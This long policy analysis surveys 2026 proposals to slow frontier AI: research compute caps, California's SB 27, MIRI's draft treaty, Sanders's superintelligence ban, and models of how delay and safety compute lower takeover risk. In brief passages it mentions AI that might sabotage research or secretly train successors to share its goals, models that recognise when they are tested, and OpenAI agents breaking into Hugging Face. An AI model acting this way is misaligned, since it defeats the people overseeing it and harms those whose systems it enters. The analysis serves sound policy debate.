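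The company then publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of around 30 projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities, so that outsiders can see whether the labels are fair. An independent auditor checks the whole disclosure. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies start by including these reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move them to a channel with more serious penalties for false statements, such as financial reporting.

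A company under a strict cap would have a strong reason to mislabel research or hide it from auditors. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough for this. They argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21% for capability research, or 40% more than the cap allowed. That would still be a large cut from 64%. The 6% figure is their own estimate for a design they published quickly, and they are not very confident in any of the details.

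### The August menu

In August 2026, before it settled on a cap as its main proposal, the AI Futures Project set out several ways to slow American companies. Lifland and colleagues put a temporary pause first. It would also cover models that companies use only internally, and it would last until the government could enforce rules that let some training resume.

After the pause, the government could require each company to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. In Larsen and Dean's example, that would cut capability research to less than a twelfth of its former share of compute. Companies would have to publish all the code and results from the 25%, with few exceptions, so they would have little reason to use it for valuable capability research that competitors could read. Auditors would therefore not have to decide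 which research counted as safety work. The government would also measure capabilities and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow.

Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could allow companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This wait is three times the longest initial wait that Amodei proposes. The rule would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or secretly train the next model to share its goals.

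If the main aim is more safety research, requiring companies to keep a minimum share of compute for customers could get in the way. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking compute for safety work from customers with taking it from capability research. In the baseline version of his model, taking it from customers early on reduces the risk almost as much as the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research. A company that had to keep 70% of its compute for customers might not be able to do this. Gan's result depends on how much safety research achieves, which nobody knows, but it shows that a government could increase safety work without slowing AI.

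### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with the support of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The bill would impose a research compute cap and a waiting period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examine it in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They advised one of the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral, but they list many faults in it.

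Both restrictions would begin on 1 April 2027. They would apply to a company that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. During the waiting period, the company could train and test a new model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. The waiting period would start when the company last changed the model's weights.

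The bill does not yet set the size of the cap or the length of the wait, so nobody can say how much time it would buy. Lifland and colleagues think a year or so would be "quite optimistic". From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI in other ways, or require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety.

Lifland and colleagues worry most that both restrictions exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could do its research with a new model just below that limit, and they think such a model could probably beat a larger one that was several months old. This may depend on how fast algorithms are improving. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a new model at the limit would match a 10²⁶-FLOP model from about 15 months earlier, so a wait of a few months would still have some effect. The wait would have much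 less effect if algorithms were improving faster. The group wants lawmakers to remove or revise the exemption.

Independent checks would also start late, in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Companies would have to report how they use their compute, but the regulator could not audit them before that date. Each company could choose how to measure its own compute. Start-ups not covered by the law could do AI research with the largest companies' newest models, and the results might reach those companies.

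Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of worldwide revenue that the bill leaves blank, whichever is higher. A single violation that lasted a year could therefore cost at least $365 million. That is more than a third of the research budget of a company that barely met the $1 billion threshold, but it would deter a company that spends tens of billions much less, so the effect on the largest companies would depend heavily on the percentage chosen.

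Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill. He writes that he would not have endorsed a bill like it a year earlier, because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks there is too little time to avoid that risk. Some OpenAI employees also support it, though one who writes as Roon has mixed feelings because he worries about caps set as a fraction of compute. Another bill introduced at the same time, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

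Congress could stop SB 27 even if California passes it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it when California's lawmakers announced their bills. If Congress passed it as drafted, a cap or waiting period for American companies would probably have to come from the federal government.

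## Limits that would stop frontier development

SB 27 would only slow frontier AI research, but stricter proposals would stop it, at least for a time, by banning either training above a fixed amount of compute or AI with certain abilities. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely be a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades.

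### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty would set these rules for training new models:

| Training compute | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | A week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods | Up to two years' work for the same chips |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴), GPT-4 (above 10²⁵) |

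Developers passed the limit on training compute years ago. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that level by 2025. The limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because they expect better algorithms to make models trained at the limit more capable.

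People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so no government could recall every copy. But nobody could train an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP, which would rule out large improvements.

Anyone whose connected chips had more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility, where inspectors could check their use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university lab might own that many, but very few individuals would. The threshold fits the training limits. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a group that hid a cluster just below the threshold would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

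The treaty would stop companies from building better general-purpose models, but they could still sell access to their existing chatbots and make AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and industrial robots. The treaty's technical body could also let a medical or self-driving system exceed the main limit.

Letting people keep using existing models was a smaller concession in 2025 than it would be now. Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much to advance superintelligence just by running. They warn that if a model can automate much of AI research, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models, which would take more invasive measures. Since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, a halt that began today would probably need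 some of those measures from the start.

### From a compute cap to a ban on superintelligence

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is older than MIRI's treaty. Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed the same limit in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. His version was stricter in one respect, because countries would have had to ban possessing and using any system above the limit, as well as developing one. As drafted, it would have required GPT-4 to be shut down in the year OpenAI released it. Developers working between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have had to show that they followed safety rules.

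Miotti's *Taking control*, written for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, adds an exception for a single multinational laboratory. Working in a secure facility, without competitors to race against, the laboratory would study how to control powerful AI. Miotti suggested that one major country could adopt a national limit first and then draft the treaty. He hoped most leading AI powers would sign within a year of the summit, but none has signed such a treaty.

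American lawmakers proposed limits this strict in 2026. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*, it would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law to make AI safe. In September, Sanders announced a proposal to ban superintelligence permanently, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban. He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. The same day, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning.

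The bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with a "precursor" trait. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company.

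The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

### Whether the bill would ban today's AI

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence more broadly than most people do. Their definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so AI that only matched people would count. It also includes any system that could easily be modified to reach that level, and any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

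The bill's list of precursor traits goes further, covering any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). The first of the six traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and companies could not use one internally. Yet the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw models that people already use.

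The wording is hard to defend against this criticism. Roll Call mentions the capacity to deceive humans as a further trait, and ordinary chatbots have that capacity. Someone who has downloaded a capable open model might be breaking the law by keeping it, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a program that only reads X-rays would presumably remain legal. Some supporters may also be willing to ban today's frontier models, but a bill that did so would be stricter on existing AI than MIRI's treaty, which is meant to prevent human extinction.

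Lawmakers could narrow the list, for example by banning only models that can hack or do research better than the best human specialists. A harder problem is that a ban based on abilities requires knowing what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate a model's training FLOP in advance, but under a capability ban it might discover that the model was illegal only after building it.

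The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it, but that it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. In November, Casar instead discussed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and said he thought it might attract some Republicans.

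### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

A ban based on abilities would not weaken as algorithms improved, but a fixed compute limit would. Suppose that a dangerous model would need C FLOP with today's methods, that the legal limit is L, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. The limit then keeps the model out of reach for this many years:

years = log(C / L) / log(g)

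Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that g is about 3. The more recent estimate that Chan and colleagues use, in which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, makes g about 6.3. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the two rates give these results:

| Compute that a dangerous model would need today | Years until it fits under the limit, if g = 3 | If g = 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 | 1.2 |
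| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.3 | 3.7 |

These figures could be too low, because a halt would leave researchers with fewer chips for testing new methods. But AI is increasingly speeding up the research, and if it doubled the pace at which methods improve, the limit would last half as long.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the slower rate. Another discovery of that size could make the limit ineffective sooner, with very little warning.

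Developers can also get better results from a trained model by letting it reason for longer before answering, or by having it attempt a problem many times and picking the best attempt. OpenAI's o-series models made the first approach prominent in 2024. Neither approach changes the model's weights, so the compute they use doesn't count towards a limit on training. Someone with many chips might therefore use a model trained within the limit to get results that would otherwise require one trained above it. It is uncertain how far this can go, since a weak model may fail at a hard problem however long it works.

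It would be a mistake to put the price of reaching a given benchmark score into the formula, because that price often falls much faster than the training compute needed to reach the score. The price is what a customer pays to run a finished model. It falls when chips get cheaper, or when companies serve customers more efficiently or accept lower profits. A developer can even lower it by using more compute for training, because a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run. A tenfold fall in price over a year therefore does not mean that a tenth of the training compute is now enough.

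### Lowering the limit or restricting research

To account for better algorithms, Miotti proposed a conference at least once a year to review the limit, which he expected countries to lower over time. MIRI's treaty also allows changes to the limit. But a lower training limit has to come with a lower limit on undeclared chips, or people could secretly train above it. If the chip limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would go from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach ordinary home computers one to two years later. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

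They therefore want to slow the improvement in algorithms itself. Their treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train AI across many scattered computers, outside monitored facilities
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would either ban each restricted project or classify it as controlled, which would let them monitor and review it. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research. The restrictions could later extend to other approaches to AI, such as imitating the brain, if those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Such approaches might need far less compute, and a limit on compute would then give little protection.

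Even an imperfect ban could make a large difference. If, for example, it slowed the improvement in algorithms so that g fell from 3 to 1.3, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would stay above the limit for almost 18 years instead of 4.2.

### What a research ban would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope their restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within the field. The boundary would be hard to draw, because a better way to train a drug-discovery model might work just as well for a general-purpose one. Some safety research could be restricted too, because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also tend to make it more useful. The ban on more efficient chips would be worse for the environment, since such chips do the same work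 with less electricity.

The US government has restricted scientific information before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain facts about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, worked them out. It is still unsettled whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question for a much larger field, in which many methods are already public.

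Until 1996, the United States treated encryption techniques as military goods and restricted their export. Strong encryption spread abroad anyway, which suggests that knowledge is hard to contain once many people have it.

Enforcement would depend on how many people could do the banned work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of a group that size. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. A project with thousands of chips and a large staff would be hard to hide, but a few people looking for a better algorithm on ordinary computers might never attract attention.

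Most researchers would probably obey the law, and a ban would take away the salaries, chips and journals the field depends on. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that governments start with funding and publication, but they accept that penalties may have to be severe. Governments would also have to interview researchers and monitor where some of them work, and an authoritarian state could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues consider such abuse a smaller danger than letting a handful of people control a superintelligence.

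### What builds up during a halt

A common objection to a halt is that chips and methods would accumulate while it lasted, so AI would leap forward when it ended. This would be a larger version of the "software overhang" that Lifland describes for delayed training runs, in which methods accumulate.

Suppose a halt restricts only training and lasts five years. If the compute available for a training run doubles every year, it grows 32-fold, and if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, they improve 243-fold. The first unrestricted run could then use almost 7,800 times as much effective compute as the largest run before the halt. Developers would have no experience with the models in between, in which they might have noticed new kinds of misbehaviour and learned to fix them. Several companies or countries could also make this leap at once, each afraid of falling behind the others.

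In this example, a halt would still not make powerful AI arrive sooner. Without a halt, and with the same growth in chips and algorithms, companies would have reached the 7,800-fold increase within the same five years and passed every dangerous level on the way earlier. Whether the delay is worth the later jump depends on how much researchers can learn about safety without stronger models to study. If Amodei is right that researchers can learn much more from current models than they could from those of 2023, a halt that left current models available for study would waste less time than one in 2023 would have.

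A research ban would also make the jump much smaller. If it stopped all progress in algorithms, only the 32-fold growth in chips would remain. Even that figure is probably too high, because companies would have less reason to buy chips if they could not train larger models, and AI chips typically last only a few years. Sanders's bill on data centres would limit the growth in chips directly, but only in the United States, and it would not stop companies from training on the chips they already had.

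Governments could also end a halt in steps, for example by raising the training limit threefold every six months and testing the new models before each increase. At that pace, working through a 7,800-fold overhang would take about four years, and a 32-fold one less than two. MIRI's treaty sets no schedule, but Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a record of several years in which researchers had solved alignment problems, and a cautious, internationally monitored project to develop the next models.

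Lifting the halt gradually works only if governments control how it ends. A country that abandoned the treaty and started a large training run could move quickly using the chips left over from the halt. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down chip production and destroying existing chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose access to today's AI, and because they think governments could track the chips instead.

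## How much delay reduces the risk

A delay gives society "more time to solve the various problems" that superintelligence creates, as Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). How much a year of delay lowers the risk depends on how quickly society solves these problems, and nobody has measured this.

### What the time is for

Most people who want a delay mainly want time for alignment research. Anthropic describes a trial-and-error method in which developers audit a model in several ways during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training to an earlier point and try again. Each attempt takes time, so a company in a close race can make fewer of them.

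Developers also need time to protect their models from theft, and governments need time to find auditors and risk assessors who understand the technology. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that it might be worth giving up several years of slowdown to have rival companies and many outside groups openly test each company's systems, because this would lead to much better safety decisions.

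Researchers might not have to solve the whole problem themselves if they can build AI that is trustworthy and competent enough to take over the safety research. In a comment on *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, a co-author writes that such AIs might solve nearly all the remaining problems, but concedes that making them competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

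How much each extra year of delay reduces the risk depends on how safety research progresses. Suppose ten years of research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 5%. If the risk fell steadily, each year would remove 4.5 percentage points. If researchers solved the easiest problems first and halved the remaining risk every three years, the first year would remove about 10 points and the tenth about 1. Or the research might not reduce the risk at all until somebody found a method that could control superintelligence, in which case a delay that ended just before that discovery would be useless.

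The timing of the delay also matters. Lifland and colleagues most want to slow the later stages, when AI is doing much of the research, because going too fast is more dangerous then and the AIs are capable enough to help with safety work. They see a weakness in a fixed compute cap, since most of the delay it produces comes earlier, when models are less capable.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of AI takeover for different amounts of political will and time. Ryan Greenblatt is an AI safety researcher, and he later became one of the six named authors of *AI 2040*, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. He describes five plans, including a Plan E in which almost nobody makes an effort:

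| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Chance of this plan | Takeover risk under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Little or none | 45% | 45% |
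| E | Almost nobody | None | 15% | 75% |

The percentages are Greenblatt's personal judgements, not the output of a model. A commenter, charbel raphael, multiplied each plan's risk by its probability and added the results to get an overall takeover risk of 38%. More than half of that comes from Plan D, because it is the most likely plan and still a dangerous one.

Moving from Plan D to Plan C would lower the risk by 25 points, about four times as much as moving from Plan B to Plan A. Greenblatt therefore thinks most effort should go into making Plans C and D work better, which depends heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. If he is right, a few months that a company really devotes to safety could reduce the risk substantially.

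His figures don't isolate the effect of time, though, because the plans also differ in how hard people try. The drop from 75% to 45% between Plans E and D comes almost entirely from effort. The figures for Plans C, B and A are better evidence about time, and they suggest that extra time has diminishing returns. Going from a few months to ten years lowers the risk by 13 percentage points, to 7%, which is still far higher than any safety target that regulators accept in other industries.

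charbel raphael considers the 13% for Plan B too low, because competition from China might prevent the United States from spending one to three years on safety. The commenter asked Claude for a new estimate and got about 27%, with a range of 15% to 45%. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, but the objection is reasonable, since a lead is only useful to a country that dares to spend it.

### Moving compute instead of slowing down

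Greenblatt's plans combine more time with more safety work. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the two in the compute allocation model mentioned earlier. The model covers one company from when AI automates all coding to when AI beats top experts at virtually everything.

At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months, and it reaches the end point in 18 months. The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets. If the company halved that compute, the research would run at 71% of its normal pace, and the company would reach the end point about four months later.

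Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both of the dangers Gan distinguishes:

monthly hazard = (danger of running the model + danger of advancing) × e^(−S)

The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. At full speed, H is 1.386, so the chance is 75%.

A regulator then chooses the division of compute that makes H as small as possible, within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the company. Customers may also lose only a limited amount of service. In the baseline, this is 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The best rules Gan found within those limits give these results:

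| Rule | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None |
| Safety research gets 15% of compute throughout | 58% | None |
| Safety research gets 26% early on, then 5% | 52% | None |
| Safety research starts with more than a third, then gets less in steps | 51% | None |
| Capability research may also give up compute | 50% | About two weeks |

In the three middle rows, all the extra safety compute comes from customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the stepped rule reduces it to 14%. Early safety research reduces the risk so much because the knowledge it produces protects against everything that happens afterwards. Taking compute from customers also sacrifices the least early on, when the company has less compute and its models are less useful.

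In the same model, a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research keeping its usual 5%, would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The stepped rule achieves about two thirds of that reduction without delaying any capability, which challenges the idea that safety depends mainly on delay. Because the rule causes no delay, the company keeps its full lead, and a government could adopt the rule without first deciding how fast AI should advance.

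In the model, delay becomes more useful when customers can give up more. If they lose 69% of their services, the best rule that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30% risk. If the rule can also take compute from capability research, the risk falls to between 15% and 21%, with a delay of three to five months. The exact figure depends on whether customers can use the compute freed once the capability research is finished.

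The best results combine delay with a large safety effort. In a companion paper, Gan has the company put all its compute into safety research first and then repeat the full-speed path of development. Within the same 12-month limit on delay, this leaves a risk of 8%, even with safety research somewhat less productive than in the baseline. So a year's delay might leave a risk of 40% or 8%, depending on how much safety research the company does. In the 8% case, customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of service, and all of the value of the first two years.

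### What Gan's numbers rest on

Gan takes the most important inputs from the worked example in which Lifland and colleagues put the risk at 75% over 18 months. They gave those numbers "for the sake of example" and stressed how uncertain the numbers were. They also guessed that limits based on risk assessments could bring the risk down to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of the 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match.

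Gan's model assumes that safety research works, so its results can't be evidence that it does. They do show that people who believe a year's pause would help that much should also expect moving compute to help a lot. Gan describes the results as implications of the example's judgements, not as estimates.

Two other optimistic assumptions are that safety knowledge keeps its full value as models get stronger, and that the danger ends once AI beats top experts, perhaps because such AI can help align its successors. In one of Gan's tests, the danger continues after that point, and a rule with fixed shares of compute leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

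Gan's case for doing safety work early also assumes that the work stays equally productive over the 18 months. Delaying it could make sense only if its productivity more than tripled in that time. Lifland and colleagues might find such an increase plausible, because they expect much more capable AIs to be helping with the research by the end.

The result also depends on how the company already divides its compute. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to figures Gan cites, compared with 45% in the model. The less compute customers have, the more it hurts them to lose some. Using Anthropic's figures, Gan concludes that the extra safety compute should come from capability research, which would mean some delay after all.

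### The delay on offer and the delay needed

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A, as Greenblatt does, and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a cautious decade spent solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping everything reversible.

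The delays that companies and lawmakers were discussing in late 2026 are much shorter than the ten years in Plan A. The research compute cap that Larsen and Dean propose would gain about a year, a tenth of that. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, or under 2%. Anthropic's postponed training run accounts for two or three days, or less than 0.1%.

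A tenth of the time could still bring much more than a tenth of the benefit. For a pause of m months at the start, with 5% of compute going to safety research, Gan's equation for total hazard is:

H = 0.027 × (1 − e^(−0.086m)) + 1.386 × e^(−0.086m)

The first part is the danger from running existing models during the pause. The second is the danger from later development, which shrinks as knowledge builds up. Gan uses the equation only for a 12-month pause. Putting in other lengths, and then repeating the calculation with safety research a tenth as productive, gives these chances of catastrophe:

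| Length of pause | Productivity as in Gan's baseline | A tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 2 months | 69% | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% | 72% |
| 3 years | 8% | 66% |
| 10 years | 3% | 49% |

With Gan's productivity, a one-year delay brings nearly half the benefit of a ten-year delay, and three years bring most of it. A one-year delay would then be well worthwhile, though a large risk would remain. With a tenth of that productivity, one year reduces the risk very little, and ten years still leave about an even chance of catastrophe. Lifland doubts that "a year or two" is enough, which fits the second column much better than the first.

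Ten years of Plan A would also differ from a ten-year pause, because AI would keep improving under supervision. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, only 8% of Americans are in paid work. Researchers could study and use far more capable AI, so they might achieve more each year than they would in a year of research on today's models. Each year would also be more dangerous, because more capable AI would be in use.

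### When only a halt seems enough

Some people think even ten years would be too short. Commenting on the plan that the AI Futures Project posted online, one person put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the leading companies keep advancing roughly as they are now. This commenter wants a complete ban on new models and thinks complicated rules that let the research continue would hardly lower the risk. Another commenter wrote that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon.

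If they are right, a year's delay does little more than postpone the catastrophe by a year. A halt protects people for as long as it holds, even if safety research makes no progress. *AI 2040* includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which one commenter describes as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. One of the scenario's authors replied that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

But a long halt needs a purpose, unless it is permanent. One commenter suggests using the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people can decide what to do about AI. The author replied that doing this for most of the world's population would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and that a small group of enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. Neither could say with confidence when a halt would have achieved its purpose.

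### When ordinary rules seem enough

Other people think AI needs no special delay. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. After someone invents a better method, companies have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. This slow spread gives society time to notice problems and fix them.

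They expect people to keep control of AI with familiar tools, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shutdowns. They want governments to focus on making society more resilient, for example through better cybersecurity. They oppose drastic limits on who can develop AI, partly because these could concentrate the technology in a few hands and create a single point of failure.

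On this view, delaying new models does little to reduce the risk, because people learn to make a technology safe mostly by using it. The benefit would also be small if the risk is as low as the 0.12% that Rosenberg's sceptics estimate. A rule that halved that risk would lower it by 0.06 percentage points, which might not justify postponing new medicines by several years.

How reassuring this is depends partly on how fast AI spreads. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that AI could manage its own adoption by doing the work of the IT departments and specialists that companies once had to hire. The essay gives regulation as the best reason to expect a longer gap, but notes that regulation delayed even the robotaxi company Waymo by only about five years.

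Slow adoption also does not protect against an AI system that goes wrong inside the company that built it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although no customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters could fairly reply that the break-in did little damage and that better isolation and monitoring might have prevented it. The main dispute is whether such ordinary precautions would also work against much more capable agents.

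AI accelerationists reject Plan A for different reasons. Semafor reports that they want faster progress and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Someone could agree with them that superintelligence is coming soon and still think that AI is not a normal technology.

### Matching the rules to the difficulty

How strict the rules need to be therefore depends largely on how hard alignment is. Roughly, the two combine like this:

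| If alignment… | Disclosure and testing | A year's delay | Ten years' delay | A halt for decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs only ordinary engineering | Probably enough | More than needed | More than needed | More than needed |
| needs a concerted effort | Helps a little | Could be enough if used well | Probably enough | More than needed |
| needs many years of research | Very little effect | Helps, but leaves a large risk | Could be enough | Probably enough |
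| is far beyond present science | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Probably not enough | The only one that might be enough |

*Different senses of alignment by default* describes a position called "tractable alignment", which is close to the second row. In this position, alignment would not happen by itself, but it could be achieved through feasible measures, including substantial funding for research, regulation of frontier development, stronger liability and coordination between companies and governments. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI development a lot, especially as AI became powerful enough to transform the world. His main doubts are about whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, particularly between countries.

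Nobody knows which row is right, and rules that suit the most likely row may still be too weak. Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that ordinary engineering is enough and a 40% chance that alignment needs many years of research. If light rules would leave a 50% risk of catastrophe in the harder case, the overall risk is 20%. That could give officials good reason to want much stricter rules, even though they think the easier case is more likely.

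Safety research can also produce evidence about how hard alignment is. If Anthropic's developers kept rewinding a model to an earlier state and retraining it, and it kept failing in the same ways, they would take this as a sign that alignment might not be tractable and would change their plans. Success would be harder to interpret, because models can recognise when they are being tested.

Some rules would also do little harm if the sceptics are right. Lifland and colleagues point out that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept a long waiting period, because they would expect the wait to make little difference.

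## How far one country can go alone

If a government slows its own AI companies while rivals abroad keep up their pace, it can delay progress by about the length of its lead before they catch up. A country that is seven months ahead and stops frontier research completely would use up its lead in seven months. At half speed, the lead would last 14 months, but the country would make seven months' progress in that time, so the delay would still be seven months.

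The leader can wait longer if the rival slows down too. When the leader pauses and the rival carries on at some fraction of its former pace,

longest pause = lead / rival's pace

With a seven-month lead, this gives:

| Rival's pace during the pause | Longest pause |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 months |
| Three quarters | 9 months |
| Half | 14 months |
| A quarter | 28 months |
| A tenth | Nearly 6 years |

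The leader would gain one year only if its rival slowed to 58% of its former pace, and ten years only if the rival slowed to 6%, which is close to a worldwide halt.

A prudent government would not use up its whole lead, because it can't know exactly how close its rival is. A tight race is also dangerous in itself. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an early statement of this view, warned that "every month of lead will matter for safety", because countries that were nearly level would feel forced to abandon caution.

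### The American lead over China

Most estimates of America's AI lead over China in late 2026 range from several months to nine months. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts American companies six to nine months ahead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lead at "several months or more". Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

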